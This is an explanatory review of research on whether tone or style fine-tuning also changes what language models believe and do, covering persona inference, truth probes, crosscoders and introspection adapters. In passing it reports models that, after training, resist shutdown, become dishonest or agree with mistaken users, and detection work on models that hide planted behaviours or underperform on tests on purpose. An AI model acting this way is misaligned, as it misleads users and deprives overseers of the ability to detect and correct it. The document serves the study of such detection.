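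The profane model gave only ten malicious answers, but the model trained on plain text gave none. The profane model also proposed sweeping left-wing policies when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, and it demanded to know what a bored user was bored with. The researcher considered all of this consistent with the kind of person who swears a lot.

This experiment comes closer than others in this area to changing style alone, because the rewriting and screening were both meant to hold everything else fixed. But it was small, and one person designed it, selected the data and classified most of the answers, apparently knowing which model had written them. The profane model was also less coherent, so some of its stranger answers may reflect general damage to the model.

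### Reactions to a late bus

A model can also pick up a belief that its training examples express only indirectly. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) borrowed a theory from cognitive therapy that a person's core belief about themselves shapes how they react to events, explain them and cope with them. They wrote short first-person reactions to everyday situations, such as a late bus, for each of six core beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and the three opposites. Each belief had about 340 reactions, and at most 1.2% of them contained words naming the belief.

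Researchers trained ten models, making a separate version of each model for each of six beliefs. Each version then answered a questionnaire with 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. The reply with the highest probability, adjusted for length, counted as the version's choice. Some parts of the questionnaire were unlike anything in training, such as how the model explains events. If training had no effect on those parts, the versions would choose their trained belief a sixth of the time on average. After training, that share was 14 to 24 percentage points higher. Training on neutral reactions to the same situations didn't have this effect.

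The belief also affected how the models answered factual questions. The models trained to be "incapable" answered about as many questions correctly as the "capable" ones when "I don't know" wasn't an option, but when it was, the incapable models chose it 2.7 to 5.6 times as often on questions that both could answer. A developer who checked the edit only with an ordinary multiple-choice exam would have found little change in the model's knowledge and missed that users would receive fewer answers.

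Wu and colleagues neither changed style alone nor tried to. The reactions in their dataset differed in the belief they expressed, which is content. But that content was about a late bus and the speaker's feelings, and the effect extended to factual questions that the data never mentioned. "A modest, self-deprecating tone" would sound like a reasonable label for this dataset.

### What kind of person writes like this?

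The usual explanation for these results is that a model infers what kind of speaker would write the training examples, then imitates that speaker in other respects too. During pretraining, it has read text by doctors, friends, salespeople and many others. A simple way to describe this is as a mixture:

p(text) = Σ p(z) · p(text | z), summing over kinds of speaker z

Here p(z) is the weight the model gives to a kind of speaker, and p(text | z) is how likely that speaker is to write the text. Training on warm replies increases the weight of speakers who write warmly. Anything else those speakers tend to do also becomes more likely.

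Suppose there are only two kinds of speaker, clinicians with a weight of 80% and supportive friends with a weight of 20%. A clinician would write a certain warm reply with a probability of 10%, and a friend with a probability of 60%. After training on one such reply, the weights are in the ratio 0.8 × 0.1 to 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.08 to 0.12, so the friend's weight is now 60%. After a second, it is 90%. If clinicians agree with a mistaken patient 5% of the time and friends do so 30% of the time, the model's rate of agreeing rises from 10% to 20% and then to 27.5%, even if both training replies are accurate.

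Real training adjusts billions of parameters and doesn't carry out this calculation, but the example shows why accurate data aren't enough. The speaker influences both style and content, so evidence about one is also evidence about the other. Ibrahim and colleagues used similar reasoning to predict their result. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths or tell white lies, so warmth and accommodation should occur together in the text that models learn from. They also suggest that people who rate answers during preference tuning may reward warmth over correctness.

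Several of Wu and colleagues' findings fit this account. The shift was mostly towards the particular belief used in training, not just towards gloom or cheerfulness. The trained belief made up 46% to 52% of the choices that shared its positive or negative slant, compared with the 33% expected if only slant mattered. Replacing some of the reactions with ones from a different belief weakened the effect more than replacing them with neutral ones. This makes sense if the model infers a single speaker behind the reactions, because a reaction from a different belief is evidence against that speaker, while a neutral one is little evidence either way.

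They also presented the same sentences in different ways. The sentences shifted the smaller Llama's choices by 22.0 points when presented as the model's own replies, by 16.5 as the thoughts of someone called Sam, and by 11.2 as examples on a therapy worksheet. If the model had learned only wording, the shift should not have depended on whose words they were. But about half the effect remained with the worksheet, and the models' judgements of other people shifted about as much as their judgements of themselves, so the models had apparently learned something broader than "I am this person".

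Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Wu and colleagues compared activations before and after training, using only questions of the kind the training data covered, and found a direction for each belief. Adding that direction to an untrained model's activations shifted its other choices towards the same belief. The largest shifts were 30% to 60% of those that training produced. This fits the idea of a speaker that the model can adopt as a whole, but it fits equally well with a simpler account in which training adds something like a steering vector with many effects, as in subliminal learning.

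If the explanation is right, training on examples of a kind speaker who also corrects people should do less harm than training on uniform warmth. Shi and colleagues' adaptive datasets are a rough test, since they include firm replies to mistaken users. In all six comparisons, models trained on these datasets scored 3 to 29 points higher on honesty under pressure than models trained on the uniformly warm versions. But the firm replies are themselves examples of honesty, so the models may just have copied them.

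### Can people see it coming?

In hindsight, a developer who understood this mechanism might have been able to predict some side effects by reading the training data and picturing its author. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that training a model on outdated names for birds made it respond as if it were in the nineteenth century. The old names suggest when their author lived. They refer to the same birds as the new names, so the training comes close to changing only wording, although a model that gives an outdated name as the current one is also making a mistake.

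Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, tested the limits of this kind of prediction. They chose eight behaviours, including answering as if from the nineteenth century, acting distressed and resisting shutdown. They then used automated searches to look for datasets of about 150 examples that would cause one of these behaviours while looking like ordinary training data. In one method, a language model repeatedly revised a description of a dataset. Other models wrote the examples and scored the results, and the search kept the descriptions that worked best. The searches produced 6,575 datasets.

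One of these datasets consists of everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress. After training on it, a model responded to criticism with repeated apologies. The effects often depended on the data and not just on the model used in the search, which had 1.7 billion parameters. The five other models tested had up to 14 billion, and 72% of the datasets had their effect on all five.

Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and pick, from eight behaviours, one that each dataset would cause. Many datasets caused several of the eight, so random guessing would have been right half the time. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check were right 63% of the time. A language model given the same task was right 86% of the time, though much of its accuracy came from choosing resistance to shutdown, which two-thirds of the datasets caused.

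These datasets differed from ordinary ones in more than style. The searches could also change the topics, requests and claims in the answers, so the results don't show that a change of tone can cause any of the eight behaviours. The effects were often modest, and some didn't appear when Ye and colleagues trained a model on the same data again. The results also don't establish the mechanism. Ye and colleagues list inference about personas, ordinary learning from data and the geometry of a model's activations as rival explanations, and offer the collection as a way to test them.

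Reading the examples may not be enough for a developer to predict what a style edit will change. Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for surprising side effects, which a developer wouldn't do, but such effects also arise by accident. They report that, after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a dataset of business skills used to train the model was found to have made it more dishonest.

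## What probes show before and after tuning

If reading the training data can't reveal everything an edit changed, a developer can look at the model's activations instead. The usual tool is a truth probe, which is trained to tell true statements from false ones. Researchers have often found that the same probe works on a model both before and after tuning. This suggests but doesn't prove that the tuning left the model's knowledge unchanged.

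### One probe on two models

The simplest truth probe needs only two averages. Researchers give the model many true statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and many false ones, and record the activations h at one layer, usually at the last token. Then they subtract:

t = (mean of h over true statements) − (mean of h over false statements)

The vector t is the truth direction. A new statement's score is h·t, the sum of the products of their matching entries. A higher score means the statement reads as more true.

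Suppose a toy model has two activations. True statements average (1, 0.4) and false ones average (−1, 0.4). The difference is (2, 0), which points along (1, 0), so the probe uses only the first activation and classifies a statement as true if that value is positive. A fact with activations (0.8, 0.3) scores 0.8.

Tuning doesn't change the number of activations, so researchers can apply the original model's probe unchanged to the edited model and measure its accuracy. They can also compute t separately in each model and compare the two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Finally, they can add the original model's t to the edited model's activations and see whether "false" answers become "true".

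### What stayed the same, and what didn't

Du, Li and colleagues (2025) did all of this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*. They compared each original model with a version given only supervised fine-tuning and with the developer's fully tuned version.

The researchers first mapped where the models store facts. They ran a model on a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its activations. Then they ran it on "The city of Seattle is in France", but replaced the activations at one token and one layer with the saved ones. If this shifted the model towards answering "TRUE", that position carried information about the fact. They repeated this for every token and layer to produce a map. For Llama, the maps of the original and tuned models had correlations of 0.98 or more on all seven sets of statements. The fully tuned Mistral had similar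 results. For the fine-tuned Mistral, the correlations were at least 0.97 except on one set, where the correlation was −0.08. The model did badly on that set, giving "TRUE" an average probability of 78% for false statements.

These maps show where a model stores a fact, but not what the fact is. A model that had learned to place Paris in Germany could still use the same tokens and layers. High correlations can also hide local differences. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Llama maps differed by up to 0.5 at individual positions.

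The truth directions were also very similar. On six test sets, the accuracy of a probe from the original Llama was within 4 percentage points of that of the fully tuned model's own probe, and on three of them it was higher. Adding the original's truth direction to the tuned model's activations flipped the tuned model's answers about as well as adding its own direction.

Refusal was different. Du and colleagues computed a refusal direction in the same way, from harmful and harmless requests. Adding this direction should make a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it should make the model comply with harmful ones. The table shows how often the fully tuned Llama refused:

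| Direction used | Harmless requests, direction added | Harmful requests, direction removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 98% |
| The tuned model's own | 100% | 1% |
| The original model's | 8% | 95% |

The original model's direction made the fine-tuned version refuse 85% of harmless requests but had almost no effect on the fully tuned model. This shows that the method can detect a changed direction, which makes the truth results more informative.

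Du and colleagues also moved activations between the original and tuned models. When they put the original model's activations into the tuned model, it almost always gave the answer that went with those activations. The reverse swap often failed. If tuning had not changed how the model represents facts, the swap should have worked in both directions.

A small example shows how swapping activations between the original and tuned models can work in only one direction. Suppose the original represents a true statement as (1, 0) and a false one as (−1, 0), and its later layers use only the first number. The tuned model represents them as (0.4, 0.6) and (−0.4, −0.6), and its later layers add the two numbers. The tuned model gets 1 or −1 from the original's activations, the same as from its own, but the original gets only 0.4 or −0.4 from the tuned model's activations, less than half its usual signal.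 Du and colleagues conclude that the old representations still work after tuning but that the model has also developed new ones.

This counts against the claim that tuning leaves a model's representations as they were. It doesn't show that any belief changed, since both toy models sort every statement the same way. It also doesn't contradict the stable truth direction, because Du and colleagues measured that direction at one token and one layer, while the swaps covered every token and layer. They present the swaps as heat maps without a success rate, so it's unclear how often the reverse swap failed. It may also have failed only because the original models work less well with unfamiliar activations.

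### Larger shifts for values than for facts

In *MENTIS*, Saha, Raina and colleagues (2026) tried to measure changes of belief more directly. They compared models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from four families, before and after preference tuning, using 20,439 prompts and 18 main concepts. Their main measure, T1, roughly tracks how much the activations rotate from one layer to the next, ignoring stretching. For each pair of neighbouring layers, they computed a matrix M of the covariances between the two layers' activations and kept only its antisymmetric part, S = (M − Mᵀ)/2. T1 is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of S.

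The average shift in T1 was 1.74 for normative concepts, such as justice, and 1.47 for factual ones. Saha and colleagues take this as evidence that preference tuning acts selectively on topics that involve values. But the factual shift is still 84% as large as the normative one, so these figures don't support the idea that tuning leaves factual concepts unchanged. Their scale is also unclear, because elsewhere the paper reports shifts between 0.002 and 0.008, compared with a baseline of almost 1.

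As a baseline, Saha and colleagues compared a model with itself and found shifts below 0.0001, so rounding errors don't explain the shifts they report after tuning. The baseline doesn't show how far a harmless edit would move the measure, which would require a model trained further on neutral text. The appendix lists the same Llama model as both the "before" and the "after" version, and does the same for Mistral. If the list were right, the shifts for these two families should have been as small as the baseline, but the reported ones are at least 16 times larger. The list is probably wrong, in which case readers can't tell which models the study compared.

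Saha and colleagues use "belief" narrowly, to mean the direction in activation space that most increases the probability of the first token of a reference answer. They say they don't mean a proposition or a human-like mental state. But the first token is often a matter of style. The plain answer about pneumonia begins with "The" and the warm one with "I'm", so if the plain answer were the reference, the model's "belief" would be the direction that most increases the probability of "The". T1 is computed from the activations alone, so it doesn't use even this direction. In two of the families, the word with the largest shift was "also", and "additional" and "helpful" were in the top ten. These shifts look at least as much like a change of manner as a change of belief.

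The concept of war is an awkward case because the benchmark labels it as factual, yet it shifted more than any other concept. Saha and colleagues respond that their measure tracks how a topic is framed in alignment and doesn't merely reproduce the labels. That could be true, but they offer this explanation after seeing the result. If a concept counts as value-laden because it moved a lot, value-laden concepts will move more by definition.

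### The same direction, a different belief

Du and colleagues conclude that factual knowledge and the internal belief of truthfulness "remain unchanged in post-training". Their evidence about directions can't establish this. In the toy model, suppose the truth direction is (1, 0) before and after an edit, but one true fact moves from (0.8, 0.3) to (−0.3, 0.5). Its score falls from 0.8 to −0.3, so the probe now classifies the fact as false even though the direction hasn't changed.

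This is possible because the direction depends on averages over many statements. Moving one fact has little effect on the direction if the fact was among those statements, and none if it wasn't. Suppose the probe uses 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements, and 100 of the true ones make this same move. The average for true statements goes from (1, 0.4) to (0.89, 0.42), and the difference between the averages goes from (2, 0) to (1.89, 0.02). The truth direction turns by only 0.6 degrees, with a cosine above 0.9999, although the probe may now classify a tenth of the true statements as false.

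A change that large would show up in the probe's accuracy, since 100 errors in 2,000 statements is 5 percentage points. But accuracy, like a test score, can hide smaller changes or changes that offset each other. On a set of general science facts, Du and colleagues' probes misclassified around a fifth of the statements in every version of Llama, and the misclassified statements may have differed between versions.

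A direction can also rotate a long way without the probe getting worse. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes to detect harmful requests in four original models and applied them to models tuned from those originals. The direction separating harmful from harmless requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. But the probes' AUC, the chance of ranking a random harmful request above a random harmless one, changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the main test. A probe's score changes only when activations move along the probe's direction, so they can move a long way at right angles to it without affecting the score. A large or small angle between two directions is therefore weak evidence about beliefs.

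### Comparing the models fact by fact

A better test would follow individual facts through the edit:

1. Before the edit, choose the facts that matter, and write a true and a false version of each.
2. Train the probe on other statements, so that it can't learn the right answers from these.
3. Score both versions of each fact in both models, and subtract the false version's score from the true one's to get a margin.
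4. Do the same for a control model that had the same amount of training without the change of style.
5. List every fact whose margin changed more than the control would lead you to expect, instead of reporting only an average.

If the false version of the toy fact moved from −0.7 to 0.5 while the true one fell to −0.3, the margin would go from 1.5 to −0.8. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar margin to measure whether belief in a fact survives training against it. A change in the margin can matter even if the margin never crosses zero. Suppose the original and edited models read the same X-ray report and then the statement "This patient has pneumonia". If the statement scores 0.2 in the original model and 0.9 in the edited one, the edited model may be more certain of the diagnosis. However, a probe's score isn't a probability, and the rise would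 need checking against the model's decisions.

A probe fitted to the original model may give wrong scores on the edited model, as it did after the cancelling edit, so a change in score doesn't always mean the model's belief changed. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) checks for this by fitting a new probe to each version of the model.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, used both the original model's probe and newly trained ones. They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama to speak as historical figures, which is close to a pure change of style. They then scored false statements that each figure would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, on a scale where the average false statement is 0 and the average true one is 1. Training on 300 answers in character raised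 these statements' scores by only 0.05, even though the model answered questions about its identity in character 98% of the time. They also tested a model that had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow dataset, and its scores for false statements that denied historical atrocities or endorsed the people behind them rose by 0.28.

This is some of the best evidence that a model can learn to speak differently while what it represents as true barely changes, at least on average. But the two kinds of probe gave different results for a more intensive form of character training. On a new probe, modern truths that the figure's era had rejected scored as less true after the training. The original model's probe didn't confirm this, but a separate test of the model's answers did, so a developer who had kept only the old probe would have missed a real change.

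The facts checked should include some from outside the edit's subject. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained a tuned Qwen model on synthetic documents meant to instil particular behaviours. The model also became more likely to treat unrelated fictional things as real. The probability it gave to the Tyrell Corporation, a company from science fiction, being real rose from 3% to 53%. The gap between real and made-up things also shrank on truth probes, mainly because the average for real things fell from 76% to 60%, while the average for made-up ones rose only from 45% to 50%. The model's answers and the probes therefore showed different changes.

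### Information that the model doesn't use

Even a fact-by-fact comparison assumes that the probe detects something the model uses. The probe might instead learn the task itself. A linear classifier given 4,096 activations can almost always sort 1,000 statements into any two groups, even random ones. Testing it on new statements catches plain memorisation, but it may still score well by matching words to labels if the same words recur.

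Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. In a control task, each word gets a random label, which it keeps wherever it occurs. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have learned them itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure, called selectivity:

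selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that is 95% accurate on the real task and 55% accurate on the control has a selectivity of 40 points. If it were 90% accurate on the control, we could learn little about the model from its accuracy on the real task. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than multilayer ones at similar accuracy. A probe built from two averages can memorise even less, so memorisation is less of a concern for Du and colleagues' results than for those from more flexible probes.

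Researchers test whether the model uses the information by removing it. To remove a direction t of length 1, they replace h with h − (h·t)t, which turns (0.8, 0.3) into (0, 0.3) in the toy model. If the model's behaviour stays the same, it didn't depend on that direction. Two studies from 2021 are the usual references. According to *Before the Choice* (2026), Ravichander and colleagues showed that probes can be highly accurate for properties that a model doesn't need for its task. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), Elazar and colleagues removed what a probe had identified and found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters for the task.

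A valid removal has to take out all the information about the property and nothing else. Removing all of it is difficult, and newly trained classifiers have recovered attributes that were supposedly removed. If a second copy remains elsewhere in the activations, the model's behaviour may stay the same even though the model did use the copy that was removed.

In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) tested six original models and their tuned versions on statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several of the original models didn't use this information in their answers. Tuning corrected the answers. Laubrock then swapped activations between the original and tuned versions of four models. By the middle layers, the correction was at the tokens after the statement, where the model forms its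 answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly so in one of the four models.

So tuning can change a model's answers about whether a statement is true while probe readings stay the same. The answers improved in this case, but they got worse on average in another test, where Laubrock asked the models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two kinds of text well both before and after tuning. A developer who looked only at the probe readings would have concluded that little had changed in either case.

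### Truth, or what people expect to hear

A probe can also pick up something that only correlates with truth. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that theirs might track how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text. In most training sets for probes, the true statement is also the one people would normally make, so the two explanations predict the same scores. They predict different scores for popular misconceptions, which are false but often repeated.

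Probe results also depend on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes on simple statements about cities and applied them to negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama, the probes got the negated statements almost exactly backwards, as they would if they detected whether the city and country belong together and ignored the "not". The problem was gone by the middle layers. At layer 12, the difference between true and false statements was still split about equally between a direction that negation reverses and one that it doesn't. Du and colleagues took their Llama truth direction from layer 12 and tested their probes on six sets of statements, none of which consisted of negated statements. The direction that stayed stable in their experiment may therefore have partly represented an association between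 words.

Poulis and colleagues also found that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model is recalling facts, and become unreliable when it has to work out intermediate results. A diagnosis that combines a scan, a fever and a patient's history is probably more like the second kind of task.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) separated truth from expectation by placing true and false statements after an instruction to play a dishonest person, so that a listener would expect falsehoods. Probes that worked well on ordinary statements had an AUC of about 0.55 on these statements, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on all the paper's kinds of statement together worked on all of them, so the model does represent truth in a general way. But steering the model along such a general direction made it slightly less confident in correct answers, while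 directions specific to one kind of truth made it more confident. The general direction may be another case of information that the model contains but doesn't use.

They also collected cases where a model gave up its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. Probes trained on ordinary truths were poor at detecting this, and tuning made them worse. The AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.62 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama and from 0.74 to 0.59 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama. A truth direction can therefore look stable on statements about cities while tuning changes how the model represents agreeing with a mistaken user. The warm models in Ibrahim and colleagues' study made many of their extra errors with mistaken users, so an ordinary truth probe is likely to be least reliable where a warmth edit does the most damage.

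## Searching the model for changes nobody thought to test

A truth probe tests for one thing, which a researcher has to choose in advance. If a warmth edit also made a model more likely to recommend expensive scans, a truth probe could easily miss the change. Model diffing is more open-ended because it compares the internals of the original and edited models to find any difference, whatever the subject.

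Measuring the size of the difference is the easy part. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, feed the same activations into a layer of the original model and the matching layer of the edited one, and treat the gap between the two outputs as the contribution of fine-tuning. They add up these gaps over all layers to get a vector F, add up the original layers' outputs to get a vector P, and compute

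|F| / (|P| + |F|)

for each prompt. The score gives the size of the contribution but not its nature. A long sympathetic opening might raise it a lot, and a missing "possible" hardly at all. There is some evidence that the contribution isn't all format, though. When Nuti and colleagues amplified it by 25% in a 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, the model's agreement with Christian beliefs rose by 24%.

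### One dictionary for two models

To learn what changed, researchers need to split the activations into parts that a person can interpret. A crosscoder, which Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2024, does this for two models at once. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, describe how it works:

1. Run both models on the same text and record their activations at one layer.
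2. An encoder turns each pair of activations into a long list of numbers, one for each feature in a shared dictionary. Each number is the strength of that feature in the text, and nearly all of them are zero. One feature might correspond to apologies and another to doubtful diagnoses.
3. Every feature has two vectors, one per model. Multiplying each strength by the feature's vector for the original model and adding up the results gives an approximation of the original model's activations. The same strengths with the other set of vectors give an approximation of the edited model's activations.
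4. Training adjusts the encoder and the vectors to make both approximations as close as possible while using few features.

After training, researchers compare the lengths of each feature's two vectors. If o is the length for the original model and e the length for the edited one, they compute

½ × (1 + (e − o) / max(e, o))

This score is 0.5 when a feature's vectors for the two models are equally long and 1 when the original model doesn't use the feature. Minder and colleagues treated a feature as belonging only to the edited model if it scored at least 0.9, meaning its vector for the original model is at most a fifth as long as its vector for the edited model. These features are candidates for what the edit added.

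### Shared features that looked new

Minder and colleagues compared the original version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, with its chat version. They first trained a crosscoder with the usual L1 penalty, which penalizes each feature by its strength f times the combined length of its vectors, f(o + e). This produced 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were also present in the original.

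The penalty can make a feature look new when it isn't. Suppose that a feature for doubtful diagnoses contributes 3 units to the chat model's activations and 0.4 to the original's, and that its strength and the weight of the penalty are both 1. The best length for the chat model, e, minimises (3 − e)² + e, so e = 2.5. The best length for the original model, o, minimises (0.4 − o)² + o, so o = 0. The feature therefore looks new, although the original model had a weaker version of it.

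A crosscoder can also represent the same concept with two features, one for each model. The penalty doesn't discourage this, because the total is f(o + e) whether one feature has both vectors or two features have one each. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which one feature seemed unique to the chat model and the other, pointing in the same direction, seemed unique to the original.

They caught these errors by calculating how much of each supposedly new feature would best fit the original model's activations. If that amount is close to the amount that best fits the chat model's, the feature isn't new. They then trained a second crosscoder with BatchTopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the strongest features, about 100 per token. Training no longer pushes short vectors to zero, and listing a concept twice takes up two of the 100 places. Most of the chat-only features from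 this version passed the check.

### What chat tuning added

The corrected crosscoder found features for both style and content, however the two are defined. One responded to the length of answer a user had asked for, and another to false statements by the user. Several were for refusal, including one that responded to a remark about disliking French people but not to a request for bomb-making instructions. A feature for questions about the model's own feelings was nearly four times as strong for "When were you scared?" as for "When are people scared?" About 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's.

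To test whether the features mattered, Minder and colleagues added them to the original model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model from there. Adding all the features cut the KL divergence between this hybrid and the true chat model by 78% over the first few tokens of a response and by 59% over whole responses. But over whole responses, adding the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct cut the divergence slightly more than adding the features did. Reading every feature in the dictionary would therefore still miss a good deal of what chat tuning changed.

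The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started responding to different text. If chat tuning made an existing feature for doubt stop activating on X-ray reports, the crosscoder might list it as new or as shared.

### Small edits

Ordinary crosscoders work less well for a small change, such as a single false fact, than for a large one like chat tuning. They are trained to approximate activations in general, and a feature that matters in one text in ten thousand barely affects how well they do that, so they learn more common features that both models share instead.

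*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the crosscoder's dictionary for features that may differ between the two models. It also trains the crosscoder to predict the difference between the two models' activations using only those features. The training text includes answers that one model or the other wrote to ordinary prompts, since the effects of an edit should appear there.

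They tested ten models with known edits, including false facts, bad advice and the preference for cats that a model had learned from lists of numbers. The method found a feature connected to the edit in all ten. An earlier design found such a feature in six of the ten, and the plain BatchTopK version in four or five (the paper gives both figures). One edited model had learned false facts about baking. When they added the feature found in that model to the original model, the original agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it had correctly denied before.

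The researchers knew what they were looking for in each model, which makes a relevant feature easier to recognise. But they also gave the results to a language model that hadn't been told what to look for, and it could usually identify at least the general subject of the edit.

Their evidence on false alarms is weaker. They report a "method-level" false positive rate of 0%, but they count a false positive whenever the method finds nothing useful in an edited model, which most people would call a miss. They also compared two identical copies of a Llama model and found no features that stood out. This test, like Saha and colleagues' comparison of a model with itself, doesn't show what the method would report after a harmless edit.

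### Traces on unrelated text

A much simpler method works surprisingly well on some edits. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (October 2025), Minder and colleagues ran original and edited models on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text that had nothing to do with the edit. They took the activations on the first five tokens, subtracted the original model's from the edited model's, and averaged the result at each position. They then interpreted this average difference in two ways:

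- They inserted it into a prompt that makes a model repeat a word, and recorded which words the model produced. For a model trained on false baking facts, the list included "culinary".
- They added it to the edited model's activations while the model answered everyday requests. When they asked the cat-loving model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about "cozy cat coffee".

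An investigator language model received these activation results, could ask both models five questions, and had to work out what the edit was for. It identified the broad purpose of 91% of the 33 edited models. An investigator without the activation results managed 39%, even with 50 questions. Both did worse on the details. The investigator with the activation results scored at least 4 out of 5 for accuracy and completeness on 30% of the models, and the one without them did so on 1%.

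The researchers think these traces are a form of overfitting. If every training example is about cake, the model can predict them better by representing cake weakly on every input. Removing the average difference made the models worse at predicting their training data and, in two of three cases, better at predicting ordinary text.

They caution that such edits are artificially narrow, so success on them may be weak evidence about ordinary fine-tuning. Adding just one sample of unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the investigators' average grade was no higher than 2. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well from mixed data, but the effect on the other two models was much smaller, so a model can apparently retain a planted falsehood while its trace fades. Broad tuning of the kind that produces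 chat models left little or no trace.

### Would a tone edit look different from a content edit?

None of the 33 models had a tone edit, so the experiment doesn't answer the question directly. A warmth edit would probably leave a strong trace, because every training example shares the same tone. But the trace would be of warmth, whatever else the edit had changed.

Suppose an edit makes a model's tone warmer, which shifts its activations by (1, 0) on every text. On texts about uncertain diagnoses, the edit also stops the model from hedging, which adds a shift of (0, 1). If one web text in a thousand is about an uncertain diagnosis, the average shift over web text is (1, 0.001), which is less than a tenth of a degree from the direction for warmth alone. An investigator would correctly conclude that the edit was for warmth and would have no reason to suspect that it also changed how the model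 discusses diagnoses. Averaging over X-ray reports instead would reveal the second shift, but only a developer who already suspected a problem with diagnoses would think to do that.

Crosscoders avoid this averaging because they can give a rare change its own feature. But a feature's name doesn't show whether it changes only style. A feature that responds to anxious users might produce only sympathy, or it might also suppress the word "possible". Researchers can test this by adding the feature to the original model's activations, or removing it from the edited model's, and having clinicians check whether the diagnoses change.

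A feature that exists in only one model isn't necessarily a new idea. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared Llama with Qwen, a Chinese model, and found a feature in Qwen for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. They point out that Llama may understand the concept without having a matching direction in its activations. So a feature found only in the edited model is evidence against the claim that both models have the same representations, but showing that answers or beliefs changed takes further tests. Most of the exclusive features they found didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also depended partly on the random starting point of training, since the party feature appeared in all three runs but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared in only two.

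### Asking the model what changed

A developer could ask the edited model to describe its own changes instead of searching its activations. Models are unreliable at this without help, so Shenoy, Yang and colleagues trained them to do it in *Introspection Adapters* (2026). They planted known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks, in several hundred copies of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of the copies describe its planted behaviour, and tested it on models edited in other ways.

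The main test used 56 models with hidden behaviours, all trained not to admit to them. An investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. It had ten guesses per attempt.

False alarms are a serious problem. When Shenoy and colleagues applied the adapter to two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33.0% of the responses reported such behaviour, compared with 15.8% for models that didn't have it. One such response would raise a developer's estimate of the chance of deliberate underperformance from, say, 10% to only about 19%. On the unedited Llama, the adapter often described behaviours from its training set that the model didn't have.

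Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (August 2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, tried something closer to a developer's real problem. They downloaded 213 fine-tuned models that other people had made for their own purposes, and measured whether each had become more or less willing to comply with 13 kinds of harmful request. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer, riskier or neither. The table shows how often the reports were right for models that the adapters had not seen in training:

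| Method | Familiar kinds of request (Qwen / Gemma) | New kinds of request (Qwen / Gemma) |
|---|---|---|
| Always giving the commonest answer | 64.6% / 53.7% | 48.4% / 51.0% |
| Probe on the activations | 66.4% / 50.9% | 45.0% / 47.1% |
| Standard adapter | 71.6% / 52.7% | 47.0% / 43.6% |
| Their improved adapter | 72.6% / 60.6% | 56.3% / 51.9% |

When both the model and the kind of request were new, the standard adapter did worse than always giving the same answer. The improved adapter beat that baseline by 8 points for Qwen and about 1 point for Gemma. Its lead is larger on a measure that gives the three answers equal weight, where it scored 43.5 for Qwen and 26.3 for Gemma, compared with about 22 for the constant answer. But unexpected side effects are likely to arise in just this setting, where both the model and the topic are new, and these reports covered only harmful requests, not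 facts.

### What an empty search is worth

Finding one change in content can refute the claim that an edit changed only style. The baking feature would be enough, since adding it to the original model reverses its answer to a factual question. Finding no such change is much weaker evidence for the claim. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to demonstrate misalignment but warns that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry, 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

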